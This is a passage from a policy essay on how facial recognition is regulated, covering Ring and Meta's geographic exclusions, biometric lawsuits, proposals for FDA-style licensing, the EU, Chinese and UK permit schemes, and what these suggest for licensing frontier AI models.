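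Portland bans private entities from using face recognition, even with consent, but only in places of public accommodation, such as shops and hotels. An injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* expressly leaves out private residences, where most doorbell cameras are. Ring still switched off face recognition across the whole city, so homeowners lose a feature that the ban appears to allow. Some of Ring's cameras watch the entrances of businesses, and the company may not be able to tell them reliably from the ones on houses.

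EFF points out that at least 16 other states have recently passed general privacy laws that often require opt-in consent for biometric data, and that Maryland's essentially forbids companies to collect such data from bystanders. Ring does not list any of these states as excluded. Many of the laws leave enforcement to state regulators, who have other priorities. Ring's exclusions therefore seem to follow the risk of an expensive lawsuit more closely than the strictness of the law. Washington, Amazon's home state, doesn't quite fit this pattern, because Ring offers the feature there even though a 2023 state law lets individuals sue over biometric data.

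Before the launch, EFF sent Amazon ten written questions and published the answers. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone besides the camera's owner, Amazon replied that it expects customers to follow the law and that the app reminds them they may need consent. It gave the same reply to a question about Washington and the states with opt-in rules. Amazon did not promise that the feature would always be off by default when asked to, and said only that customers control whether to turn it on. It was more direct in saying that the processing happens in the cloud, that Ring does not train models on the data, and that Ring is technically unable to tell police every camera that has seen a particular person.

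The answer about police matters because more than 2,000 law enforcement agencies had partnered with Ring by 2022, according to Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring’s new facial recognition feature*. The answer about consent may not hold up in court, because Amazon makes and stores the templates itself and so could have consent duties that reminding customers does not meet.

On 1 June 2026, Charles Sigwalt of Virginia filed a proposed class action against Amazon and Ring in a federal court in Washington state. He alleges that Ring cameras scanned his face without notice when he visited friends and relatives, and seeks at least $5 million for everyone in the country whose face Ring's facial recognition feature has scanned. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, his claims rest on general law, including Virginia's consumer protection and computer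 crime statutes, along with negligence and intrusion on privacy.

Sigwalt's lawyers use the exclusions against the company, arguing that Ring "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws" and chooses not to (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sued Over Ring Security Camera Facial Recognition Feature*, 2026). I expect a judge to be sceptical.

Switching the feature off in Illinois shows that Ring knows where its cameras are, but not that it could run the feature lawfully there or that running it in Virginia is illegal. If courts accepted the argument, companies would take a greater risk by excluding a place, because plaintiffs everywhere else could use the exclusion against them.

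In September 2026 Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that broad state laws can't create biometric claims that legislators never authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Wyze, a competitor of Ring, also leaves these places out. In *Friendly Faces*, a thread on Wyze's user forum, a Texan complains that the app blocks the company's version of the feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec. Another user advises him to ask his politicians for a law that protects companies from liability. Exclusion can thus turn disappointed customers against the law, though one thread doesn't show that many of them lobby. The Texan's case also led to a question in the thread about why Google could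 offer familiar faces when Wyze could not.

### Google and Facebook

Google's Nest cameras have recognised familiar faces for years, although not in Illinois. Google accepted the legal risk of offering the feature in Texas, and in 2022 the state's attorney general sued, alleging that the cameras captured the face geometry of any Texan who came into view. The suit also covered Google Photos and Google Assistant, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025).

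Google agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion, which the state's Attorney General called the most any state had recovered from Google over privacy. The sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing, so nobody outside the negotiations knows how much of it was for the face scans. MediaPost's *Google To Pay $1.375 Billion To Resolve Texas Privacy Battle* reports that Google admitted no wrongdoing and said the claims concerned policies it had "long since changed". Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so the settlement equaled about five days' profit. Lawsuits have continued. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* describes a proposed class action by Virginia residents, similar to Sigwalt's.

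Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photos in 2010. After Irish regulators objected, it switched the feature off across the European Union in 2012, but it kept scanning faces in Illinois, where users sued in 2015. In 2019 it began replacing the suggestions for all users with a setting that stayed off unless they turned it on. A judge approved a $650 million settlement of the Illinois case in February 2021. That November Facebook shut the system down worldwide and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

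The Illinois case surely contributed to the shutdown, but it did not require Facebook to stop in Brazil or India. Facebook cited public concern and a lack of clear rules, and it was also facing a scandal over documents leaked by a former employee. Photo tagging is also harder to divide by state than a doorbell. A user in Ohio can upload a picture of a cousin from Chicago, and Facebook would have to scan the cousin's face to find out who it was. Clearview had a similar difficulty with its scraped photos, which may help explain why its Illinois settlement included nationwide limits.

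Withdrawing did not erase liability for earlier scans. Texas sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022 and obtained $1.4 billion two years later.

Meta returned to face recognition in October 2024, about three years after withdrawing from it completely. It started comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with photos of the celebrities they imitated, and testing video selfies to help people recover locked accounts. Reuters reported that the trial would leave out Illinois, Texas, Britain, the EU and South Korea, the same kind of geographic exclusions that Ring uses. Meta later extended the tools to Britain and the EU for people who opt in. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the company was planning to let its camera glasses identify people.

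### The pauses of 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their pauses within days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its face comparison service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights.

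None of the three companies seems to have formally ended its pause, but each pause had limits. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, with an exception for finding missing people. A Justice Department inventory later showed that the FBI was starting a project that used the same Amazon image service to find things such as weapons in pictures. Amazon said this was consistent with the pause. In 2023, IBM won a contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office that included face matching. IBM said the face matching was not general-purpose. Congress still hasn't passed the law that Microsoft asked for.

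The pauses are weak evidence about the effect of local bans. Cities had been passing bans for a year by then, but the companies acted after a national outcry, and their restrictions depended on who the customer was rather than where the customer was. The pauses removed three well-known suppliers, but police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview. Amazon's pause also didn't cover home use, so the company could still add face recognition to its doorbells five years later.

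### What each response costs a vendor

Some invented numbers show why exclusion is so common. Suppose 2.5 million American households use a doorbell feature like Ring's and each brings in $60 of profit a year, for a total of $150 million. If 100,000 of these households are in Illinois, the state contributes $6 million. Suppose also that the Illinois cameras scan two million different people who have not consented.

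The vendor could build a version that recognises only people who have agreed to it, if engineers can find a lawful way to do this. Suppose that version costs $10 million to build and earns half as much profit per household, and that maintaining two versions costs another $5 million a year. Suppose also that a simple location check costs $1 million, and that a vendor that carries on as before has a 50% chance of having to pay a settlement of $100 per person. Facebook's Illinois settlement came to a little less than $100 for each of the nearly seven million people in the class.

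| Response to the Illinois law | First-year cost | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off in Illinois | $7 million | $6 million of lost profit and $1 million for the location check |
| Build a separate version for Illinois | $18 million | $10 million to build, $5 million to maintain and $3 million of lost profit |
| Change the product for everyone | $85 million | $10 million to build and $75 million of lost profit |
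| Carry on | $100 million | Half of a $200 million settlement |
| Withdraw everywhere | $150 million | All of the profit |

Illinois reduced the possible damages in 2024. The state's supreme court had held in 2023 that a company broke the law again every time it scanned the same person, and acknowledged that this could mean "annihilative liability". If each of the two million people passed a camera 50 times, damages at $1,000 per scan would reach $100 billion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Right of action* now allows a person "at most, one recovery" for repeated collection by the same method, which lowers the maximum for negligence to $2 billion. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court applied this limit to cases already pending. The court also stressed that judges may award less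 than the maximum.

The amendment cut the vendor's theoretical liability by 98%, but exclusion remained its best choice. Carrying on would be better only if the expected liability fell below $3.50 per person, or a settlement of less than $7 per person if the vendor had a 50% chance of paying. Legislators can therefore reduce damages a great deal before vendors have reason to ignore the law, at least where one lawsuit can cover millions of people.

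The vendor's cheapest option changes as more states adopt the same law. Let *s* be the share of its national profit that comes from places with the rule. In millions of dollars, exclusion costs 150*s* + 1, a separate version costs 15 + 75*s*, and changing the product for everyone costs 85. Exclusion is cheapest until *s* reaches about 19%, and the separate version is cheapest from there to about 93%. Illinois and Texas together have roughly 13% of the American population, so on these numbers the vendor would remove the feature in both states rather than build a separate version. A larger group of states could get a version built for them, but the vendor would extend it to everyone only if almost the whole country had the rule.

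The thresholds depend on the invented costs. If running two versions cost $60 million a year instead of $5 million, the vendor would change the product for everyone once just over half of its profit came from strict states.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to other countries through the market. Companies adopt EU standards to sell in Europe, then find it easier to apply them everywhere. Bradford argued that this happens when a jurisdiction has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make strict ones. The rules must also target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must be unable or unwilling to follow different standards in different markets.

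A local rule is more likely to change a product everywhere if the company can't easily sell a different version in each place. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put it on new iPhones worldwide in 2023, since making two kinds of phone would have been expensive. But when another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, because software can check where a phone is. Amazon can limit face recognition on its doorbells by location in the same way. Portland's market is also too small to influence Amazon's national plans. Illinois has strict rules and lawyers ready to enforce them, but nothing else that would push Amazon to apply those rules nationwide.

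This limits what one city or state can achieve with a use ban. A ban can protect people inside that city or state, even from a company as large as Amazon, but an Illinois resident who visits Indiana can still walk past a camera that scans faces. The same limit makes local bans easier to defend politically, since people elsewhere can still use the product.

### Frontier AI can be divided only in part

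A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can switch it off in one country and keep it running elsewhere. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy information. During the dispute it also gave users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training.

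Anthropic could not respond this way in June 2026 because the government's order depended on users' nationality rather than their location. Developers cannot respond this way with open-weight models either.

Training is much harder to vary by state. A developer spends months and often hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run, then offers the resulting model to everyone. If Illinois required developers to remove certain material from the training data, a company could train a second model for Illinois, leave the state, or train one model that satisfies Illinois and sell it everywhere. Adjustments made after training cost less to vary, because a company can apply stricter filters to requests from one state without retraining the model.

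California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put their heaviest duties on large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares their requirements, though it describes the Illinois bill as it stood before the governor signed it. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether a company could confine each duty to the state that imposes it.

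| Duty on large developers | States | Can a company confine it to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | All three | No, anyone can read the plan and it covers the whole model |
| Report serious safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Partly, but the company must detect incidents fast enough for the strictest state |
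| Pay for an independent audit | Illinois | No, the auditors examine procedures that apply to every user |
| File ownership details with a state agency | New York and Illinois | Yes |

Two of these duties should have effects well beyond the states that impose them. A researcher in Idaho can read a safety plan that California made a company publish, and an audit required by Illinois may uncover a weakness that affects users in every state. Withdrawing from a state's market would also be costly and might not work. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so blocking users there might not free them from its law.

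But the evidence for a Brussels effect is still thin. California's law has applied only since January 2026. No developer appears to have withdrawn its models from the state, but the law mostly requires disclosure, and the leading developers were already publishing safety plans. None of the three laws specifies what data a developer may train on, so they are not a test of whether one state can change a training run for the whole country.

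### Who may regulate development?

The federal government can settle that question through preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order. It couldn't repeal state laws, but it directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

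That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer models and how people use them, and general laws would remain in force. Illinois could presumably keep suing companies that scan faces without consent, so Ring would have no new reason to turn on Familiar Faces there.

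The draft would also replace much of what the states require. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks that specified dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Licensed auditors would check the companies every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. These duties and the bar on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

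Supporters of preemption have a good argument about training rules, because a training run can't be divided by state. When Portland bans face recognition in shops, nearly all of the burden falls on Portlanders, who can vote out the council. If a state dictated how developers train their models, people in the other 49 states would get the altered model without any say in it. Two states could also make demands that no single model could satisfy. Because such rules would have national effects, a national legislature is the obvious place to settle them.

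Opponents reply that Congress has repeatedly failed to make such rules while the states have acted. Policy analysts cited by Broadband Breakfast warn that a federal law could limit how much protection states can offer instead of setting a minimum. Critics of the draft also say that states would lose the power to regulate development, the stage that matters most for safety. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed a separate attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws.

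The argument that companies can't train a model separately for each state is stronger against laws that states might pass than against the ones they already have. Disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois give other states useful information at little cost, and the three laws are very similar so far. Because the federal draft copies most of their duties and adds more frequent audits, states would mainly lose the power to go further if the federal rules proved too weak.

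The line between development and use would also be hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a state law on how companies offer chatbots would probably survive, but that this is less clear if complying means changing how a company trains or tests the model. A state that copied the EU's nudifier ban would face this problem. The state could call the rule a condition on selling an image generator, while a developer could argue that the only reliable way to comply was to train the model differently. Texas has drawn a clearer line in its biometrics law, which since January has exempted the training of AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual.

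## What would it take to license face recognition use by use?

Licensing face recognition use by use would require an agency that approves systems for stated purposes before they go on sale, inspects the places that install them, and keeps collecting reports of errors. No country appears to have such an agency. The closest schemes in force are more limited. The European Union requires police to get approval for each live search, and China requires organisations to register large collections of faces.

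### The 2020 proposal

*Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) contains the most detailed design. Its four authors are American computer scientists, one of whom, Joy Buolamwini, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. They propose a federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. The FDA approves a drug for listed purposes, with warnings about who should not take it, and does not expect it to be safe for everyone. The four think face recognition needs to be regulated the same way.

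A manufacturer would begin by writing a statement of intended use that specifies whom the system should recognise, who will operate it and where, what light and photo quality it needs, which decisions it may support, and which uses are forbidden. The permitted conditions should lie strictly inside the range in which the system is safe and effective, so that a photo slightly darker than allowed doesn't cause serious harm. The manufacturer must also estimate how likely people are to ignore the statement and what harm would follow. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer narrows the statement and repeats the analysis.

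The office would then put the product in a risk class. Sorting personal photos is low risk, unlocking a phone is medium, and searching for a suspect in a database of felons is high. The manufacturer can suggest a class, but the office makes the final decision. The same software can fall into different classes depending on its purpose.

Approval would cover a type of deployment, such as retail stores. A panel of experts would examine the manufacturer's evidence and approve or reject the product for that type. For low-risk products, NIST's general tests might be enough. Riskier products would need evidence from the conditions in which people will use them.

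For high-risk products, and some medium-risk ones, someone would have to approve each deployment after the office had approved the product, much as a doctor has to prescribe an approved drug to a particular patient. For police body cameras, Learned-Miller and colleagues suggest three layers: approval of the product, approval by affected communities in the region, and certification of each officer after training.

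After that, manufacturers and users of medium- and high-risk systems would have to keep statistics on known false matches, missed matches and other harms. If errors persisted, the product might face a recall. But the statistics would cover only known errors, and missed matches are hard to detect. A detective who gets no match cannot tell whether the suspect was absent from the gallery or the software failed to recognize him.

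### A thyroid test in a pharmacy

The four scientists work through a hypothetical example in detail, in which free pharmacy kiosks offer to screen customers for hyperthyroidism. In this condition, the body makes too much thyroid hormone, which can visibly change the face. The kiosk photographs customers who agree. If the software finds a high risk, it sends a private email to the customer's doctor, who decides whether to follow up.

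They assign the kiosk to a type called public facial screening systems, which covers diseases that do not spread from person to person, and assume for simplicity that its risk is medium. A false alarm causes anxiety and an unnecessary appointment, and might bias the doctor towards a wrong diagnosis. A missed case delays treatment, although the customer might have gone undiagnosed without the kiosk too. People could end up worse off than with no kiosk if they take a negative result as proof that they are healthy and skip their check-ups, so the kiosk would need a clear warning. The analysis also has to cover children playing with the camera and thieves who steal medical data for blackmail.

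Each region might need its own check because the software may be less suited to some populations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 people use the kiosks and 1% have the condition. If the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will send 900 correct warnings and 4,950 false ones. In a region where it wrongly flags 10%, it would send 9,900 false warnings among the same number of people. A national average would hide this difference, so Learned-Miller and colleagues would certify the kiosks separately for each region with distinct demographics or a different majority language.

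This example is easier to license than most uses of face recognition. American law already treats software that screens for a disease as a medical device, so the FDA could regulate this kiosk without a new office. The customer also consents, stands to benefit, and can check the result with a blood test. When police scan a crowd, most of the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it and get no direct benefit from the scan.

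This difference is behind the objection that a licence makes surveillance respectable. An accurate system for tracking protesters could be "safe and effective" in a narrow sense and still be intolerable. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, from a civil liberties group, argues that most uses of such technology should be illegal, with only narrow exceptions. The designers of the American office reply that risk includes threats to civil rights, and they leave room for bans. Buolamwini described the paper as a starting point for "redlines and guidelines", according to the University of Massachusetts' *Researchers call for new federal authority to regulate facial recognition tech*. The office could refuse to license protest tracking, but the proposal doesn't list any use that it must refuse, so a future director could approve what an earlier one had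 rejected. People who want a total ban would rather have it in a statute.

### Off-label use

Doctors often prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA has not approved. This is called off-label use, and in the United States it is generally legal. Learned-Miller and colleagues suggest being stricter with face recognition by making it illegal to use a system outside its stated purpose.

Misuse can cause most of the harm even when it is rare. Let *v* be the share of uses that break the statement, *h* the average harm of a permitted use, and *H* the average harm of a forbidden one. The average harm per use is then (1 − *v*)*h* + *vH*. If *h* is $1, *H* is $500 and *v* is 1%, the average is $5.99, of which $5 comes from misuse, so an office that studied only the permitted uses would miss about five-sixths of the harm.

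On the technical side, the proposal would have software or a person check that every input falls within the approved conditions. The system would then reject a blurred or blank photo instead of suggesting a name. This check would not have prevented a 2017 case in New York, described in a 2019 report by Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law. Detectives had only a poor image of a man stealing beer and thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photo of Harrelson and arrested a man from the results. The check would not have caught this because the Harrelson photo was presumably of high quality. Preventing this kind of misuse takes training, search logs that somebody reads, and penalties for officers. San Francisco and Austin needed all of these to enforce their bans too.

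### Software with no intended use

A general software library, such as the free models from InsightFace, has no single intended use, since the same code can sort holiday photos or search for a suspect. Learned-Miller and colleagues would not license libraries. If company A builds a product with company B's library, only A needs approval, but its application must include extensive testing of B's component. B would then have a commercial reason to document its library well, because A would avoid a component that might get A's product rejected. Suppliers could also sell a thoroughly tested version at a higher price for high-risk products.

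This should work for companies that sell to customers who need approved products. It gives the volunteers behind a free library much less reason to apply for approval, and it doesn't reach people who download the library for their own secret use. Organisations that build a system for themselves fall in between. A police department, for example, could assemble one from free parts, and nobody would have submitted it for approval. Medicine has the same gap. American hospital laboratories that develop their own tests have mostly escaped FDA review, and in 2025 a federal court struck down the agency's attempt to change that. A face recognition law could close the gap by treating anyone who builds a system for official or commercial use as its manufacturer.

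### Why a good test score is not enough

Letting anyone use software that passes a standard test would be simpler than licensing each use. Virginia's accuracy rule for police software comes close to this. Learned-Miller and colleagues argue that a fixed test, or benchmark, can measure only how software performs on photos and people like those in the test.

In NIST's tests, some systems wrongly matched photos of two random people less than once in 10,000 attempts. When the two people came from the same country and were of the same sex and age, the systems did so more than three times in 1,000. Suppose a men's prison searches a gallery of 1,000 inmates of similar age and origin for someone who isn't there. If comparisons are independent, the lower error rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one false match, and the higher rate gives about 95%.

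Benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because developers adjust their software to do well on a familiar test and scores rise faster than performance elsewhere. NIST reduces this problem by keeping its test photos secret, but developers can still learn from one another which methods score well.

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2020, which weakens the case for licensing as a remedy for errors on good photographs. It weakens the case less for errors on bad photographs, and not at all for harms that come from accurate matches. A regulator has good reason to reject a product with a bad accuracy score, but can't use a good score to decide whether a particular shop should be scanning its customers.

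### How many applications, and who can afford them?

The amount of work licensing takes depends on what each permit covers. In New York in the late 2010s, requiring a permit for each police face recognition search would have meant about 5,500 decisions a year, while licensing the department's whole system would have meant one decision and perhaps an annual review.

Licensing each shop's use of face recognition separately could overwhelm a licensing office. Suppose 20,000 American shops apply and each application takes 20 hours to review. The reviews would take 400,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people if each spends 1,600 hours on reviews. If the shops belong to chains with an average of 50 branches, and each chain applies once, five people could review the 400 applications in a year. But the office would then miss local differences between shops, which are the reason for checking individual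 deployments.

The proposal tries to keep the caseload manageable. Low-risk uses may need no individual approval, companies would pay fees towards the cost of review, and a new product could rely on the office's analysis of an earlier one of the same type. The FDA allows a similar shortcut for medical devices and calls the earlier product a predicate device. Because each new device needs to resemble only an earlier one, small changes can add up to a device quite different from the last one tested thoroughly. Some metal hip implants reached American patients this way, without clinical trials, and later failed at high rates. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended replacing this route.

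Fees and testing also favour large companies. If an approval costs $2 million, that comes to $200 per customer for a vendor with 10,000 customers and $40,000 per customer for one with 50. Learned-Miller and colleagues reply that a small firm could start with low-risk products or supply components to others. That helps newcomers to the industry, but not a small firm whose only product is a better police search tool. The FDA reduces its fees for small businesses, and a face recognition office could do the same, though the fee is often small compared with the cost of gathering evidence.

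### Permits in force and on paper

Governments and researchers have tried or drafted several narrower schemes. The table sets them beside the American proposal.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2020 | Selling a system, and installing a high-risk one | A new federal office, with local approval for some uses | Tests and a risk analysis for the stated use | Not adopted |
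| EU AI Act | A live police search in a public place | A court or independent authority | Grounds showing the search is necessary and proportionate, and a rights assessment | No known totals of approvals or refusals |
| China's 2025 rule | Storing the faces of 100,000 people | The provincial internet regulator reviews a filing | Impact assessment, security details and proof of consent | 69 Beijing organisations had begun filing by July 2025 |
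| Australian model law, 2022 | Developing or deploying a system | The organisation rates its own risk, and a regulator can overrule it | A published impact assessment | Apparently not enacted |
| UK plan, 2026 | Use by police and other public bodies | Not settled for individual uses | Independent tests for bias | No bill published by mid-November 2026 |

In the EU, a country must first pass its own law allowing police to use live face recognition. Police must then ask an authority to approve each operation, and the authority must limit it to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start immediately but must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop and delete the data and results. Police must also notify two regulators of each use, and the European Commission must publish annual totals.

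Once totals of approvals and refusals exist, they will be hard to interpret. A very high approval rate could mean that judges approve everything, or that police don't submit weak requests. American judges have refused only a few dozen of the tens of thousands of wiretap applications since 1968, and people still disagree about which explanation is right.

The bigger limit is that the EU permit covers little of what police currently do. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) lists 16 member states whose police already search recorded images after an event. The permit doesn't apply to these searches because it covers only live identification, which must happen without "a significant delay", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Tracol also reports that Austrian police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects. At that volume,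 a court could easily review every search. The Act has separate rules for searching recordings, among its duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them.

An organisation in China has 30 working days to file with the regulator once it holds the faces of 100,000 people. CTILS's *Practical Guidelines for Facial Recognition Filing* (2025), written by Dentons lawyers who have helped companies file, explains that an organisation must add up the people across all its uses, from staff clocking in to customers paying by face, and count each person once. The regulator often queries inconsistencies between the impact assessment, the consent forms and the other documents. Affiliates with the same purposes and methods, including chain stores, can file together.

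A filing is weaker than a licence because the organisation has already collected the faces. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted guidance on filing of facial recognition technology applications* notes that organisations already above the threshold had until 14 July 2025 to file, and that all filers must file again after a substantial change. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* gives the only available count, which is 69 organisations in Beijing, whose filings were then under review. That seems low for a city of more than 20 million people, but nobody has published how many organisations there hold enough faces to be required to file. The count also doesn't show whether the regulator rejected any filings.

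Still, large galleries are a sensible target for the Chinese rule because they are fairly easy to find, and the rule's threshold spares small shops from filing. Those shops can also misidentify customers, and only the other rules, such as those on consent and security, apply to them. Georgetown University's translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* comes with a warning about another gap, an apparently unrestricted exemption for research and training AI models.

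The Australian model law is a draft framework by Nicholas Davis, Lauren Perry and Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney. Organisations would assess where their software is used, how well it works, what decisions it feeds into, and whether people can freely refuse it. They would register the assessment with a regulator and publish it. High-risk uses would be illegal unless the regulator permitted them or an exception applied, such as one for police under special rules. The regulator would not have to review every system in advance. But companies would have an incentive to understate their risks, so the scheme would depend on the regulator and the public noticing when they did.

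### Britain's unfinished plan

British police scan crowds with live face recognition, and senior officers authorise the operations. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had left too much to officers' discretion, because no clear rules governed where they could use the system or whom they could put on a watch list. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asked whether some uses should need higher or independent approval.

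Several respondents wanted something close to the American design. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), from a university research project, proposed three risk levels. High-risk activities would need a regulator's advance approval and previously certified technology. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* also called for advance approval of high-risk activities, and the legal reform group JUSTICE (2026) wanted it for the riskiest deployments, along with public registers. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) preferred the EU's combination of listed purposes and independent authorisation. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) would keep internal police approval and add an independent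 decision only for specified deployments, making the caseload much smaller.

The government answered on 4 November 2026 with the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which promises independent tests for bias, a legal code of practice and a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It doesn't mention outside approval before a deployment, so if the law follows it, police will be able to start without that approval, and the watchdog will have to persuade a court to stop them. Two weeks later, in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge individual applications and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs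 Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), he expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which would apply the plan in England and Wales.

The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. A licensing body would also want to know how many people the cameras scanned, how many they wrongly flagged, and what happened to crime in similar places without them.

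At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The government says a new law will allow face recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. But registered sex offenders are not necessarily wanted. Under use-by-use licensing, police would probably have to justify checking on them as a separate purpose.

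### Why the United States has no such office

The American proposal appeared on 29 May 2020, four days after George Floyd's murder, and many cities were soon considering bans. A city council could pass a ban in one evening, but creating the proposed office required an act of Congress, a budget and specialist staff. Learned-Miller and colleagues had deliberately left open which part of the government would house the office, so no existing agency had a reason to lobby for it.

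Congress has since failed to pass even narrower bills on face recognition. Parts of the technology industry have opposed regulation as a threat to innovation, though the four scientists saw some evidence that companies wanted common rules so that careful firms wouldn't lose business to careless ones. Federal agencies may be a bigger obstacle, because the office would need the power to stop immigration officers from using their phone app, and recent administrations have wanted to use the technology more.

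A new regulator also seems less urgent because existing ones can already act. Besides its order against Rite Aid, the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025 prohibited IntelliVision from falsely advertising its software as free of racial and gender bias. These cases show an agency can act without a licensing law, but only after a company has misled or harmed people.

The FDA got much of its power from disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1976, after a contraceptive implant had injured thousands of women, Congress required approval for high-risk medical devices too. Face recognition has harmed people one at a time, often without their knowing the software was involved, and no single case has shocked Congress into creating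 an office to license it.

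## What do those licensing schemes show about permits for frontier AI?

The face recognition schemes are a better guide to how a government should run a permit system than to what the permits should cover. A regulator can approve a camera system for one stated use, but a general-purpose model has no limited use to approve. In the summer of 2026 the US government nevertheless decided when two companies could release their newest models to the public, without a licensing law or a published standard. Members of Congress have proposed several replacements, but none appears to have become law as of early December.

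### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable models. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller plan. Its authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted regulators to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and possibly require a licence to release or even train a frontier model. They argued for acting before release because dangerous abilities can appear without warning and capable models spread quickly after release.

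That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent licensing body. It would have covered general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models used in high-risk situations, and the senators gave face recognition as an example of the second group. To keep a licence, a developer would have had to manage risks, test models before release, govern its data and report incidents. These conditions concern how a company works rather than what its customers do with the product.

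The two senators introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fines at $1 million a day or more. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the tests as a way to generate options for managing risks, so the bill is closer to a compulsory test than to a licence. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have advanced.

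### What would a permit approve?

The 2020 plan for a federal face recognition office relied on each manufacturer's statement of intended use. The developer of a general model can't write such a statement, because customers use the same model to draft letters, write software and look for flaws in other people's software. If a regulator divided those uses into 10,000 types and each type needed 20 hours of review, reviewing one model would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 125 reviewers. The developer would probably release a successor before they finished.

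The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require developers to publish each new frontier model's intended use. But no other duty in the bill depends on the use they state, and a developer could presumably write "general assistance".

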